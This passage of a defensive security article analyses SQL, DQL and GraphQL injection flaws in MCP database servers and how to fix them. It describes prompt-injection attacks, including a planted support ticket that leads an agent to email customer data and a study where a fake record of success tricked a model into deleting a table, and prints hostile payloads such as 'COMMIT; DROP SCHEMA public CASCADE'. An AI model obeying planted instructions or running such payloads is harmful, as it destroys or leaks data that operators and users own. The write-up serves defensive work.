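Which view is right depends on how a deployment treats `execute_dql`. If the client runs every tool without asking the user, the attacker can use `execute_dql`, and the flaw gives them almost nothing more. The same is true of someone who has the access token for a server running over HTTP and calls its tools directly. If the client asks the user to approve every call, the user at least has a chance to notice DQL operators in a cluster ID.

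The flaw matters more when the client runs the lookup tools automatically but asks the user before running `execute_dql`, because injection through a lookup tool avoids the only human check. A client that relies on the read-only hint alone will ask before running `execute_dql` only if that tool lacks the hint, but a tool that runs purely read-only queries could truthfully carry it.

The injection matters most when an operator has blocked `execute_dql` but left the server's token unchanged. The advisory's central premise is then false, because the injection restores access that the operator meant to remove. A score of 4.3 is reasonable for the server as Dynatrace shipped it, but too low for a deployment like this.

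How much data an injected query can read depends on the login method. Every vulnerable line sets its first data source before the argument, so an attacker who wants other data has to add a second query with a DQL command such as `join` or `append`. With the default browser login, the server requests all its permissions at once and reuses the same token for every tool, so the second query could read logs. If the operator supplies an OAuth client ID and secret instead, the server requests only the permissions each tool needs. A query injected into `find_entity_by_name` could then read information about entities but not logs.

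An operator who wants to keep an agent from reading logs should therefore restrict the credentials as well as the tool list. If the credentials lack the `storage:logs:read` permission, neither `execute_dql` nor an injected query can read logs.

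## SQL table and database names in the SQLite, MySQL and Apache Doris servers

The corrected Azure handler can pass a table name as data because Kusto has a `table()` function. Ordinary SQL has no general equivalent, and MCP servers for SQLite, MySQL and Apache Doris pasted names into their queries instead.

### Why a driver cannot bind a name

When a database prepares `SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = ?`, it looks up `stocks` in its catalogue, the internal record of every table and its columns. The entry determines which columns the asterisk stands for, what type of data `symbol` holds and whether an index can speed up the search. SQLite then compiles the statement into a small program that includes the table's location in the database file, before the driver binds any value. PostgreSQL sometimes waits for the values before choosing a query plan, but it still resolves every name beforehand.

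SQL's grammar doesn't allow a placeholder in place of `stocks`, because the database would have no table name to look up, so the query fails with a syntax error. Some drivers, such as PyMySQL, quote each value and insert it into the query text instead of sending it separately. They would turn the table name into `'stocks'`, which MySQL treats as a string, so that query fails too.

A placeholder for a column name can fail without any error. SQLite accepts `ORDER BY ?` because a query can sort by any expression. If the code binds `price`, SQLite treats it as a string that is the same for every row, so the sort has no effect. A developer who runs into this problem may go back to pasting the name into the query, which works for most inputs that aren't malicious.

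### The SQLite reference server

Anthropic published its SQLite server to demonstrate MCP and labelled it as unsuitable for production. The package's page, PyPI's *SQLite MCP Server*, lists six tools. Three of them take a whole SQL statement, and only `describe_table` takes a table name. Theory Delta's *MCP database servers’ “read-only mode” is a string check* (2026) prints the line that uses it:

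```python
results = db._execute_query(
    f"PRAGMA table_info({arguments['table_name']})"
)
```

`PRAGMA` introduces SQLite's own commands for inspecting and configuring a database, and `table_info` lists a table's columns. Theory Delta's hostile argument is `users); DROP TABLE users; --`, which produces:

```sql
PRAGMA table_info(users); DROP TABLE users; --)
```

The deletion probably fails, although Theory Delta presents this as a way to run arbitrary SQL. The server uses Python's `sqlite3` driver, whose `execute` function raises an error if the text contains a second statement. An attacker can't do much with the first statement either, because SQLite allows nothing after the closing parenthesis of a `PRAGMA` command. The line is still worth fixing, because the same argument could become destructive in a fork that switched to `executescript`, which runs several statements, or to another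 database's driver.

The security company Trend Micro describes the better-known attack on this server, which doesn't involve a table name, in *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*. In the example, customers submit support tickets through a web form, and the application stores them through the SQLite server. New tickets start as "pending", and a safety check may screen them for prompt injection at that stage. A support engineer or bot later uses an agent to work through the tickets marked "open".

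The attacker writes SQL in the body of a ticket. The SQL completes the entry that the application is inserting and adds a second one, already marked "open", that contains instructions for an AI model. When the agent later reads the open tickets, the model follows those instructions and uses a separate email tool to send the attacker a file of customer data.

None of the server's tools builds an `INSERT` statement around a ticket. The statement most likely went through `write_query`, one of the tools that take whole SQL statements, after the agent or the application had pasted the customer's text into it. Python's limit of one statement might not help here, because a single `INSERT` can add several rows.

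The SQL injection lets the attacker control the ticket's status and so bypass the safety check. If a deployment has no such check, an attacker can put the same instructions in an ordinary ticket without SQL injection, and fixing the query would not prevent this.

Trend Micro's suggested patch adds an optional `params` list to the raw-query tool, so that the agent can write placeholders and send the ticket's text separately. This helps only when the model uses the list. The patch also refuses any query that contains a semicolon, which blocks a second statement but not an additional row. For an application that only needs to file tickets, a narrower tool is safer:

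```python
@mcp.tool
def add_ticket(body: str):
    """File a new support ticket"""
    with conn:
        conn.execute(
            "INSERT INTO tickets (body, status) VALUES (?, 'pending')",
            (body,))
```

Here the developer writes the statement and sets the status, and the caller supplies only the text. The benefit disappears if the same agent can still use `write_query`.

### 5,000 forks and no patch

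Trend Micro reported the flaw to Anthropic on 11 June 2025. Anthropic replied that the flaw was out of scope because the server was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. The project's maintainers had archived the server on 29 May. On the same day they closed *Fix* (eilonc-dev, 2025), a proposed change to `write_query`, because they no longer accepted contributions to that server. According to the proposal, `write_query` blocked only `SELECT` statements, so a caller could already use it to drop a table. An attacker with access to `write_query` would have gained little from injection through `describe_table`, even if it had worked.

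According to the archive's notice on Glama's *MCP-Brave-Search* page, the code comes with no security guarantees and will receive no further fixes. Anthropic's decision is consistent with that notice, but it leaves everyone who copied the code to fix their own version.

Trend Micro counts more than 5,000 forks made before the archiving and infers that thousands of agents now contain the flaw. The fork count is weak evidence of how many vulnerable copies are in use. A fork copies the whole repository, and this one held many reference servers, including those for Slack, Google Maps and GitHub, so many people who forked it may never have run the SQLite server. The count also leaves out anyone who installed the server as a package without forking the repository.

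### A table name in a resource address

An MCP server can offer resources as well as tools. A resource is a piece of content that a client reads by its address, or URI, using a `resources/read` request. In mysql_mcp_server, a community-built server for MySQL, each table has an address such as `mysql://customers/data`. BlackBird_BB (2026), in *designcomputer mysql_mcp_server 0.2.2 SQL Injection*, reported the code that handles these addresses in May 2026:

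```python
parts = uri_str[8:].split('/')
table = parts[0]
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {table} LIMIT 100")
```

The first line drops the eight characters `mysql://` and splits the rest at each slash. The second line uses the part before the first slash as the table name. For the address above, the query reads up to 100 rows from `customers`. The handler doesn't check that the name belongs to a real table, so whoever writes the address can add SQL to the query, for example a `UNION SELECT` that appends rows from another table.

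A developer who reviewed only the server's tools would miss this flaw. The address isn't a tool argument, so no tool's input schema covers it, and a client that asks the user to approve tool calls may read a resource without asking. A review has to cover every kind of request the server accepts.

BlackBird_BB describes three ways to supply a hostile address: prompt injection, a malicious client, and interception of the messages between client and server. The first two are realistic, but the third is less so for a server that communicates through standard input and output, because an attacker who can alter that traffic generally already controls part of the user's machine.

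The consequences depend on the MySQL account. BlackBird_BB writes that a typical deployment uses root, the administrator account, which can read every database on the server. If the deployment uses root, an attacker could reach another database by supplying an ordinary-looking name of the form `database.table`, which MySQL parses as a database and a table. The rest of the query stays the same, with no need for `UNION` or any other operator.

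The flaw's official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-11529 Detail*, lists versions up to 0.2.2 as affected and recommends upgrading to 0.3.0.

### A database name in front of the query

The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for fast analysis of large amounts of data, had more protection than the SQLite and MySQL servers. According to the security company Akamai, which examined about 300 official MCP servers, the Doris server authenticated each user, assigned a clearance level from "Public" to "Secret" and validated queries before running them. Akamai still found a way to bypass the validation (CVE-2025-66335).

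The Doris server's `exec_query` function takes five parameters, including the query and `db_name`, the database to run it in. The server did not validate `db_name` before putting it in front of the query text. Apache's advisory, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), places the flaw in "query context handling", which suggests that the server was selecting a database before running the query, as SQL's `USE` statement does.

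The validator checked only the first portion of the query, and `db_name` came at the front, so the caller could control what was checked. The caller could supply a value that began with a harmless statement, ended it with a semicolon and continued with a statement that the validator never checked. If the validator ran on the combined text, even a valid `db_name` would have weakened the check by pushing the caller's query past the checked portion.

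Validating only the `query` argument would not have solved the problem either, because the server would still have added `db_name` to the query text unchecked. A validator protects a database only if it checks the complete, exact text that the database will run. Many servers use a weaker check that only tests whether a query starts with `SELECT`, and it fails for related reasons.

The database name doesn't have to be in the query text at all. Doris uses MySQL's network protocol, which has a separate message for choosing a database. In PyMySQL, the code looks like this:

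```python
conn.select_db(db_name)
cur.execute(query)
```

A semicolon in `db_name` is now just part of the database name, and no database has that name. The validator only has to check one argument, but it must still check the whole value.

Apache rates the flaw as moderate, while Akamai says an attacker with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the Doris database. Both say the flaw bypasses query validation, which makes it serious for operators who relied on that validation to restrict users. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report, but did not post its advisory to the oss-security mailing list until 17 April 2026. Version 0.6.1 contains the fix.

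### Quoting a name correctly

If a name has to appear in the query text, code can quote it as an identifier. Each database has its own quotation marks for names, and the usual way to include one of those marks in a name is to double it. For PostgreSQL, the Python driver psycopg does this with `sql.Identifier`:

```python
from psycopg import sql

query = sql.SQL("SELECT * FROM {} WHERE symbol = %s").format(
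    sql.Identifier("public", table))
cur.execute(query, (symbol,))
```

`sql.Identifier` quotes each part separately, so for the table `stocks` the query reads from `"public"."stocks"`. The first part is the schema, PostgreSQL's term for a named group of tables. If `table` contains a dot, the dot stays inside the second pair of quotation marks and can't redirect the query to another schema. The `format` method here belongs to psycopg's SQL object; Python's ordinary string formatting would insert the name without quoting it.

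Code that builds a query inside PostgreSQL can use the database's own `format` function, where `%I` quotes an identifier:

```sql
EXECUTE format('SELECT count(*) FROM public.%I', tbl) INTO n;
```

In psycopg, `%s` is the placeholder for a bound value, but PostgreSQL's `format()` function replaces `%s` with the text unchanged. A developer who moves a query from Python into a PostgreSQL function that uses `format()` can therefore introduce an injection flaw without changing the query's text.

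SQL Server puts names in square brackets, and its `QUOTENAME` function doubles any closing bracket inside:

```sql
SET @sql = N'SELECT TOP (100) * FROM dbo.' + QUOTENAME(@table);
EXEC sp_executesql @sql;
```

`QUOTENAME` accepts up to 128 characters, the maximum length of a SQL Server name, and returns NULL for anything longer. It doubles each closing bracket and adds an outer pair, so a name made of 128 closing brackets becomes 258 characters. If the developer stores the result in a variable that holds only 128, SQL Server cuts off the end, including the closing bracket that kept the name separate from the rest of the query.

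MySQL uses backticks and SQLite uses double quotation marks. In Python, one line is enough for each:

```python
def mysql_name(name):
    return "`" + name.replace("`", "``") + "`"

def sqlite_name(name):
    return '"' + name.replace('"', '""') + '"'
```

The functions are not interchangeable because MySQL, by default, reads text in double quotation marks as a string. In MySQL, the output of `sqlite_name` would cause a syntax error after `FROM` and a sort by a constant after `ORDER BY`. For compatibility with old programs, SQLite may also read a double-quoted name as a string if no column has that name, so a misspelt sort column can give unsorted results instead of an error.

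An allowlist avoids this problem for column names. PAIML's *SQL Safety and Injection Prevention*, part of a course on building MCP servers, uses a separate allowlist of sortable columns for each table.

### Looking the name up in the catalogue

A tool for exploring a database needs to accept tables that its developer has never heard of. The catalogue can supply the list of valid names, much as `.show tables` did for Kusto. In a catalogue query, the name is a piece of data to search for, so ordinary binding works. One SQLite server on Glama's *describe table* page uses this approach for the whole tool:

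```python
results = db._execute_query(
    "SELECT sql FROM sqlite_master WHERE type='table' AND name=?",
    (table_name,)
)
```

SQLite's catalogue, `sqlite_master`, has a `sql` column that holds the statement that created each table. The agent can read the table's column names and types from that statement, so the handler doesn't need a `PRAGMA` command.

A developer who prefers the tidier output of `table_info` can bind the name there too. According to SQLite's documentation, a query can call certain `PRAGMA` commands as functions and pass the name as an argument. The reference server's vulnerable line then becomes:

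```python
results = db._execute_query(
    "SELECT * FROM pragma_table_info(?)", (table_name,)
)
```

This is the best repair for `describe_table` because it takes the name out of the query text, leaving nothing to quote.

Reading a table's rows is harder, since the name has to follow `FROM`. The MySQL server's resource handler needs both a lookup and quoting:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT table_name FROM information_schema.tables "
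    "WHERE table_schema = DATABASE() AND table_name = %s", (table,))
row = cursor.fetchone()
if row is None:
    raise ValueError("No such table. List the resources for valid names.")
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM {mysql_name(row[0])} LIMIT 100")
```

`information_schema.tables` is part of MySQL's catalogue, and `DATABASE()` limits the search to the current database. The final query uses the spelling stored in the catalogue, `row[0]`, instead of the caller's input, because MySQL may ignore differences such as capitalization when it compares the two.

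A table name still needs quoting after a successful lookup. Kusto's naming rules exclude quotation marks and brackets, but MySQL, PostgreSQL and SQLite allow almost any character in a quoted name. Someone with permission to create tables could give one a name that contains SQL. The lookup would find it, and a handler that pasted the name into a query without quoting it would run the SQL. Theory Delta warns of this attack for agents that explore a database before writing queries, because they may pass every table name they find to `describe_table`. A Rust server with source code on docs.rs validates the table name and then quotes it before running `PRAGMA table_info`.

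### A correctly quoted name can still be the wrong table

Neither quoting a table name nor looking it up in the catalogue checks whether the agent is allowed to read that table. If an agent should read only `stocks` and `funds` but an attacker supplies `salaries`, the name passes both steps and the query returns everyone's pay.

A second flaw in the Doris server combined an injection with a missing permission check. Kirs (2026), in *CVE-2025-66336*, reports that the server pasted a database name into a query for metadata (information about the database's structure) and ran the query without passing on the caller's authorisation context, the record of what the caller may access. Quoting the name would have stopped the injection, but a caller might still have been able to get metadata for a database they had no right to see.

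In PostgreSQL or MySQL, an operator can enforce the limit in the database itself by giving the server an account with access to only two tables:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON stocks, funds TO agent_reader;
```

This is PostgreSQL syntax. If `agent_reader` has no other permissions on `salaries`, the database blocks that role from reading the table, whether the table name comes from a parameter used as intended or from an injected query.

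In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the setup instructions of 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases with the operations in their code. The instructions for 207 of the servers (81.5%) specified broader privileges than the code needed. Of these, 47 explicitly specified root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of the 47 servers contained only `SELECT` and `INSERT` operations. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three metadata tables. The comparison couldn't cover queries that a user configures or an agent writes at run time, so some servers may have needed broader privileges than their code showed.

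Ma and colleagues also built a program that gives each server process a maximum level of access (read-only, write or administrative) and blocks any SQL above it, even if the database account allows it. In their test, it stopped a server meant to be read-only from dropping a table. It would not stop that server from reading `salaries`, because reading any table is a read-only operation. Ma and colleagues rely on the database's own permissions to limit which tables can be read.

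Database permissions apply to the account that connects. If several people use one server through one account, the database can't tell them apart, so the server has to check each caller's rights to each table. Those checks work only if the server's queries are free of injection. Datasette, Simon Willison's tool for publishing SQLite databases on the web, has a permission system that can keep some tables private. In *19 posts tagged “sql-injection”*, Willison describes a 2026 fix for an injection flaw that let anyone with access to one public table read the private tables in the same database. Datasette enforced its rules in the application, so the injected query could bypass them.

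SQLite has no user accounts, which makes it harder to keep an injected query from reading private tables. The simplest solution is to keep those tables in a separate file that the MCP server never opens. Alternatively, the server can use Python's `set_authorizer` method to register a function that SQLite calls while preparing a statement. SQLite passes it the name of each table and column that the statement would read, and the function can refuse any table that isn't on the caller's list. Since SQLite has already parsed the query by then, the check covers every table the query would read, including any that an injected clause adds.

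Some servers don't need a table parameter. The SQLite server *mcp sqlite* can turn each query that its operator has written in advance into a separate tool, with arguments only for the values. An agent that looks up stock prices could use only these tools. The server also offers `sqlite_execute`, which runs any SQL the agent writes, so the predefined queries restrict the agent only if the operator disables that tool or the client blocks it.

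## Whole SQL queries and read-only checks in the PostgreSQL server

Anthropic's PostgreSQL server, a reference implementation like the SQLite one, has one raw-query tool, `query`, whose only parameter is `sql`. Because the agent supplies the whole query, the server has no separate values to bind or quote. Instead, the server is meant to restrict the query so that the agent can read data but not change it.

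Language models wrote whole queries before MCP existed. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues tested applications built with LangChain, a library that has a model turn a user's question into SQL, runs the SQL and has the model phrase the answer. The only limits on the queries were instructions to the model. With LangChain's default prompt, the chatbot ran any query a user asked for, including one that deleted a table. An instruction to run only `SELECT` queries stopped a simple request to delete a table, but not a longer one that included a made-up record of the deletion succeeding. Text planted in a job advert made an agent change another user's email address. Five of the seven models tested could run the chatbots reliably. Of those, only GPT-4 resisted the email attack, and none resisted the others. Pedro and colleagues named this kind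 of attack prompt-to-SQL injection.

Some developers have since moved the limits into code. `SQLChatAgent`, part of the agent framework Langroid, now parses each query and by default allows only `SELECT`, according to Checkmarx's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*. The change fixes CVE-2026-25879, which let attackers use prompt injection to run programs on the database's machine if the database account had enough privileges. Anthropic's server also sets its limit in code, but relies on the database to enforce it.

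### A read-only transaction that the caller can end

The monitoring company Datadog analysed the server in Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025). Without its error handling, the handler does this:

```typescript
const client = await pool.connect();
await client.query("BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY");
const result = await client.query(sql);
await client.query("ROLLBACK");
client.release();
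```

A transaction is a group of statements that a database keeps or undoes together. The second line starts a transaction in which PostgreSQL blocks changes to data, and the third runs the agent's query inside it. `ROLLBACK` then ends the transaction, and `release` returns the connection to a pool for later calls.

This design has an advantage over searching the query for forbidden words, because PostgreSQL itself determines which operations count as writes. If the agent sends `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE`, which would delete every table in the default schema, PostgreSQL rejects the command because the transaction is read-only.

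The weakness is in the third line. When code gives `client.query` only a string, the driver sends PostgreSQL a simple query message, which can contain several statements separated by semicolons. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* explains what happens if one of them is a `COMMIT` that closes the current transaction: the statements after it run in a new, implicit transaction. That new transaction is not read-only unless the session's default says so. With Datadog's hostile argument, PostgreSQL receives these three lines:

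```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;
COMMIT; DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;
ROLLBACK;
```

`COMMIT` ends the read-only transaction before it has restricted anything, and `DROP SCHEMA` then deletes the tables. The later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo the deletion. Because no transaction is in progress, PostgreSQL issues a warning rather than an error, and the handler continues normally.

In Datadog's scenario, a company connects a customer chatbot to its database through this server. A user tells the chatbot that a migration is under way and asks it to run the hostile text "as is". The PostgreSQL driver for Node.js accepts the second statement in that text. Python's `sqlite3` driver would have rejected it, as it probably did in the SQLite server's `describe_table`.

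An account without permission to delete tables would stop this example. Datadog recommends using one, but also shows an attack that works anyway:

```sql
COMMIT; SET statement_timeout TO 1;
```

The `SET` command makes PostgreSQL cancel any statement in this session that runs for more than one millisecond. Any account can change this setting for its own session. `ROLLBACK` would have undone the change if it had been made inside the original transaction, but `COMMIT` had already closed that transaction. The connection therefore returns to the pool with the new limit, and the next caller's queries fail. By default, the pool discards a connection only after it has been idle for ten seconds, so on a busy server the limit could last much longer.

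### Why a prepared statement closes the gap

Datadog's patch changes how the handler sends the query and what it does with the connection afterwards:

```typescript
const result = await client.query({
  name: "sandboxed-statement",
  text: sql,
  values: [],
});

// later, in the clean-up step
client.release(true);
```

The list of values is empty, so this code binds nothing. According to *Queries* in the node-postgres documentation, giving a query a `name` makes it a prepared statement, which the driver sends to PostgreSQL in a parse request. PostgreSQL allows only one statement in such a request and reports a syntax error if it finds a second. The rule was meant to keep the protocol simple, and its security benefit is a side effect.

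The caller can now send either `COMMIT` or `DROP SCHEMA`, but not both together. `COMMIT` alone only ends the transaction, and `DROP SCHEMA` alone fails because the transaction is read-only. PostgreSQL's own parser determines where a statement ends, so a semicolon inside a string causes no trouble. Trend Micro's patch for the SQLite server, however, would reject a harmless search for text containing a semicolon.

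`client.release(true)` closes the connection instead of returning it to the pool, so no altered setting can reach another caller. The patch also needs this because the driver parses a named query only once per connection, and every query here has the same name. The drawback is that each call needs a new database connection.

A maintainer could easily undo the fix by accident by removing the statement's name, which looks pointless in code that never reuses the statement. If the statement has no name and no values to bind, the driver goes back to sending a simple query message. Datadog's patch includes a comment explaining the name's purpose.

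The server's first release, on 19 November 2024, contained the flaw, and a researcher reported it through HackerOne eight days later. Datadog found it independently and submitted a report with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, a code-editor company with its own fork of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released it the same day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May but archived the server that day without publishing a fixed package. In August 2025, the vulnerable package still had about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Automated builds inflate download counts, but they are better evidence of use than the SQLite server's fork count because each download is a copy of this server.

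### Three checks on the query's text

Other servers inspect the query before it reaches the database. ExecuteAutomation's database server, which supports PostgreSQL among others, has a tool called `read_query` that looks only at the first word. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) prints the test, which works like this:

```typescript
const text = query.trim().toLowerCase();
if (!text.startsWith("select")) {
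  throw new Error("Not a SELECT query");
}
```

This flaw, CVE-2025-59333, has a severity score of 8.1. The server uses the same PostgreSQL driver as Anthropic's server, so a caller can send a harmless `SELECT` followed by a semicolon and any other statement.

A prepared statement would stop that, but a single `SELECT` can still have side effects because it can call functions. The advisory's example is `pg_terminate_backend`, which ends another database session. To reproduce the problem, a tester starts a five-minute query, finds its process number with `read_query`, and ends it with a second `SELECT`. PostgreSQL's `SELECT ... INTO` creates a new table without calling any function. The advisory lists every version up to 1.1.0 as affected and gives no fixed version.

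Several SQL statements stacked in one string have defeated similar checks elsewhere. Node.js Security describes the same mistaken assumption about `client.query` in a server from the database company Xata, whose maintainers removed the code. Sawicki, in *CVE-2026-48774*, reports a variant in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and MySQL databases. ProxySQL's `run_sql_readonly` tool checked the first word of the query and searched for forbidden terms, but the list of terms omitted `RENAME TABLE`, so a caller could put that command after `SELECT 1;`.

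MySQL accepts stacked statements only if the client enables them, and ProxySQL had enabled them. In Sawicki's test, the tool returned only the result of the `SELECT`, although the database had also renamed the table. An agent, or a person reading its results log, would have seen a successful read. ProxySQL fixed the flaw in version 4.0.9.

A more elaborate check failed in the MySQL server from Amazon Web Services (AWS). It used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to find statements that a read-only tool should refuse. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) disclosed that a caller could bypass the check by putting comments inside a statement. The regular expressions did not treat these comments as white space, according to Amazon's fuller description in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026). The bypass could let a query read and write files.

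A harmless clause shows the mismatch:

```sql
ORDER/* newest first */BY created
```

MySQL treats a comment between `ORDER` and `BY` as a space, so it reads `ORDER BY`. The pattern `ORDER\s+BY` doesn't match because it allows only white space between the words. A pattern for a forbidden pair of keywords fails in the same way.

Removing comments before the check is also harder than it looks, because databases define comments differently. According to MySQL's *Comments*, two hyphens start a comment only if white space or a control character follows them. MySQL therefore calculates `5--2` as 5 minus −2, while a checker that follows standard SQL would discard `--2` as a comment, even though MySQL runs it. AWS fixed its server in version 1.0.23.

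The third server comes from StarTree, which offers services based on Apache Pinot, a real-time analytics database. Akamai reported that the server's validator checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, which let a caller read from any table. Akamai discusses this as part of CVE-2026-49257, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026) attributes the CVE's severity score of 10.0 to missing authentication. By default, the server accepted requests from any machine that could reach it and ran them with its own Pinot credentials. Callers could also create and change schemas through other tools, so a better query check alone would have given little protection.

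The two sources also disagree about which versions are vulnerable. Akamai lists those up to 1.1.0, because StarTree then added an optional login. OSV lists every version up to 3.0.1, because the login stayed off by default. An operator should follow OSV and install 3.1.0, which refuses connections from other machines unless the login is on. Version 3.1.0 also replaces the first-word test with a SQL parser that allows only a single read-only statement.

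ExecuteAutomation's and AWS's checks failed because they parsed SQL differently from the database. ExecuteAutomation's test examined only one word of the text, while PostgreSQL parses all of it. AWS's patterns required white space in places where MySQL also accepts a comment. The Doris validator made a similar mistake by examining only the first part of a query. An attacker needs only one query that passes the check but does harm when the database runs it. StarTree's check had a further problem, because even a perfect test for `SELECT` doesn't determine which tables the caller may read.

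### What each safeguard guarantees

The common safeguards for a raw-query tool, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Nothing against a deliberate attack, though it catches some honest mistakes | Any command, function or spelling that the patterns miss |
| SQL parser | An accurate reading of the query, if the parser follows the database's own grammar | Any part of the parsed query that the code forgets to check |
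| Single-statement interface | One statement per call | Everything that one statement can do |
| Account with few rights | Refusal of any operation the account has no right to perform | Everything the account may read or run |

Pattern matching is weak even when developers keep adding patterns. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) acknowledges that the list of forbidden keywords in the company's PostgreSQL server was incomplete. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the code before and after the fix. The old list blocked the word `SET` but not the function `set_config`, which also changes settings, because the pattern looked for `SET` as a whole word and an underscore counts as part of a word. Some function names also got through if the caller put them in double quotation marks.

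A parser avoids these errors because it turns the query into a tree whose nodes represent its parts. The server can then allow only certain kinds of node. Postgres MCP Pro, a server from Crystal DBA, has a restricted mode that works this way and also checks the names of functions that a query calls. VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that the check skipped functions in the `FROM` clause, where PostgreSQL accepts a function in place of a table. A caller could put `pg_read_file` there to read files on the machine running the database.

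VulnCheck gives the flaw a severity of 9.2, and Forkast reported it before any patched release existed. The parser had identified the function correctly, but the code that walked the tree did not apply the rule to that kind of node. A safer design refuses every kind of node that the developer has not explicitly considered. It will reject some legitimate queries at first, but the agent can rewrite them, and the developer can extend the list of accepted nodes.

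A single-statement interface ranks above a parser because the database enforces it, whereas a parser may split statements differently from the database. It doesn't protect the database on its own, since `DROP SCHEMA` is also a single statement. It helps in Datadog's patch because it keeps the caller inside the read-only transaction.

PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* warns that a read-only transaction still allows some writes to disk. Its list of forbidden commands omits `COPY ... TO PROGRAM`, which sends data to a program on the database's machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) reports that this command passed the keyword check in AWS's PostgreSQL server. The command could run operating-system commands only if the server's account was a superuser or had the right to execute programs.

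### The database account as the boundary

The database account's privileges limited the damage in most of these cases. `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` and `pg_read_file` need privileges that ordinary PostgreSQL accounts don't have, and MySQL requires the `FILE` privilege to read or write files on the server. AWS's bulletin on the MySQL flaw describes read-only mode as a best-effort safeguard and states that "the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user."

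AWS's bulletins on its PostgreSQL server explain how to set up such an account. It should never be a superuser or the cluster's master user, because those accounts bypass row-level security, can read stored credentials and can end other sessions. For read-only use, the earlier `agent_reader` account, which can read only two tables, also needs permission to connect and to use their schema:

```sql
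GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE market TO agent_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON stocks, funds TO agent_reader;
ALTER ROLE agent_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The last line makes each new transaction read-only by default, so a write after `COMMIT` would fail even in the unpatched server. However, a caller can turn the default off, so grants are needed to actually stop writes. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* warns that it isn't really a security setting, because anyone can revoke it in their own session.

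Google's managed PostgreSQL service has a stricter version of this setting, `cloudsql_session_read_only`. Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* recommends it for several uses, including sessions with MCP tools. If an operator sets it to `locked` for an account, the caller cannot change it during the session. The setting also blocks functions with side effects, including `pg_terminate_backend`, which an ordinary read-only transaction permits.

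Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, a blog post from a company that sells database tools, reports that the researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers in 2026. Draxlr concludes that an account with only `SELECT` rights cannot write, whatever SQL arrives, but some PostgreSQL functions are an exception. A developer can mark a function `SECURITY DEFINER`, which makes it run with its owner's rights instead of the caller's, and every account can call new functions by default. An account with no write permissions could therefore change data by calling such a function in a `SELECT`. Before connecting an agent, an operator should find these functions and revoke access to any that write. Read-only transactions add a second barrier because they also apply inside functions.

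Denying writes leaves the question of what the agent may read. When Pedro and colleagues gave their chatbot an account that could only read, it stopped every attack that changed the database, but a user could still dump the whole `users` table. Their remedy was a program that rewrites each query before it runs. If user 5 asks for everyone's email address, the database receives this instead:

```sql
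SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The inner query removes other users' rows before the model's query reads the table. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average and stopped both attacks that read forbidden data. But it depends on a parser outside the database finding every reference to `users`, so it has the same weakness as Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode.

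Pedro and colleagues chose to rewrite queries because they considered database permissions too coarse, applying only to whole tables. However, PostgreSQL, the database they used, can also grant access to individual columns. Its row-level security adds a condition to every query on a table, much as their program did, but inside the database.

Row-level security needs care when the caller writes the SQL. HOL suggests that a caller could have used `set_config` in AWS's server to turn `row_security` off and defeat the policies. This probably wouldn't work from an ordinary account, because PostgreSQL then reports an error instead of returning the hidden rows. Policies that identify the current user by a session setting that the application fills in are a greater danger, because a caller who can run `set_config` can change that setting to someone else's ID. An operator who offers a raw-query tool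 to several users should instead connect each user through a separate database account and write the policies to check the account's name, which the caller can't change with a setting.

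## GraphQL strings and variables in GitHub's Agentic Workflows code

Many companies offer outside programs a web API instead of letting them query the database, and the company's own servers decide what each request may read or change. GraphQL is a query language for such APIs. In June 2026, an automated scan flagged code that pasted IDs into GraphQL text in gh-aw, GitHub's Agentic Workflows project, which runs AI agents inside GitHub's automation service. The IDs came from GitHub's own API, and nobody reported an exploit. The case is still instructive because a single statement in the code escaped one value but inserted the value next to it unescaped.

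### How a pasted ID adds a second change

A GraphQL request lists the fields it wants, and a field can take arguments:

```graphql
query {
  repository(owner: "octokit", name: "graphql.js") {
    description
  }
}
```

Here `repository` is a field with two arguments, and the request fetches the description of the repository that matches them. The server checks every request against a schema, which lists the available types, fields and arguments. The first word of the request gives the type of operation, such as `query` for reading data or `mutation` for changing it. One mutation can contain several changes, which the server makes in order.

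GitHub publishes a JavaScript library for sending these requests. In a proposal to its maintainers, not-an-aardvark (2018), in *Consider using an API design that prevents injection attacks*, imagined a careless function that adds a star to a repository. In simplified form, it sends this:

```javascript
await graphql(`mutation {
  addStar(input: {starrableId: "${repoId}"}) { clientMutationId }
}`);
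```

A hostile `repoId` can turn that into two changes:

```graphql
mutation {
  addStar(input: {starrableId: "repo-1"}) { clientMutationId }
  updateTopics(input: {topicNames: ["evil-topic"],
    repositoryId: "repo-2"}) { clientMutationId }
}
```

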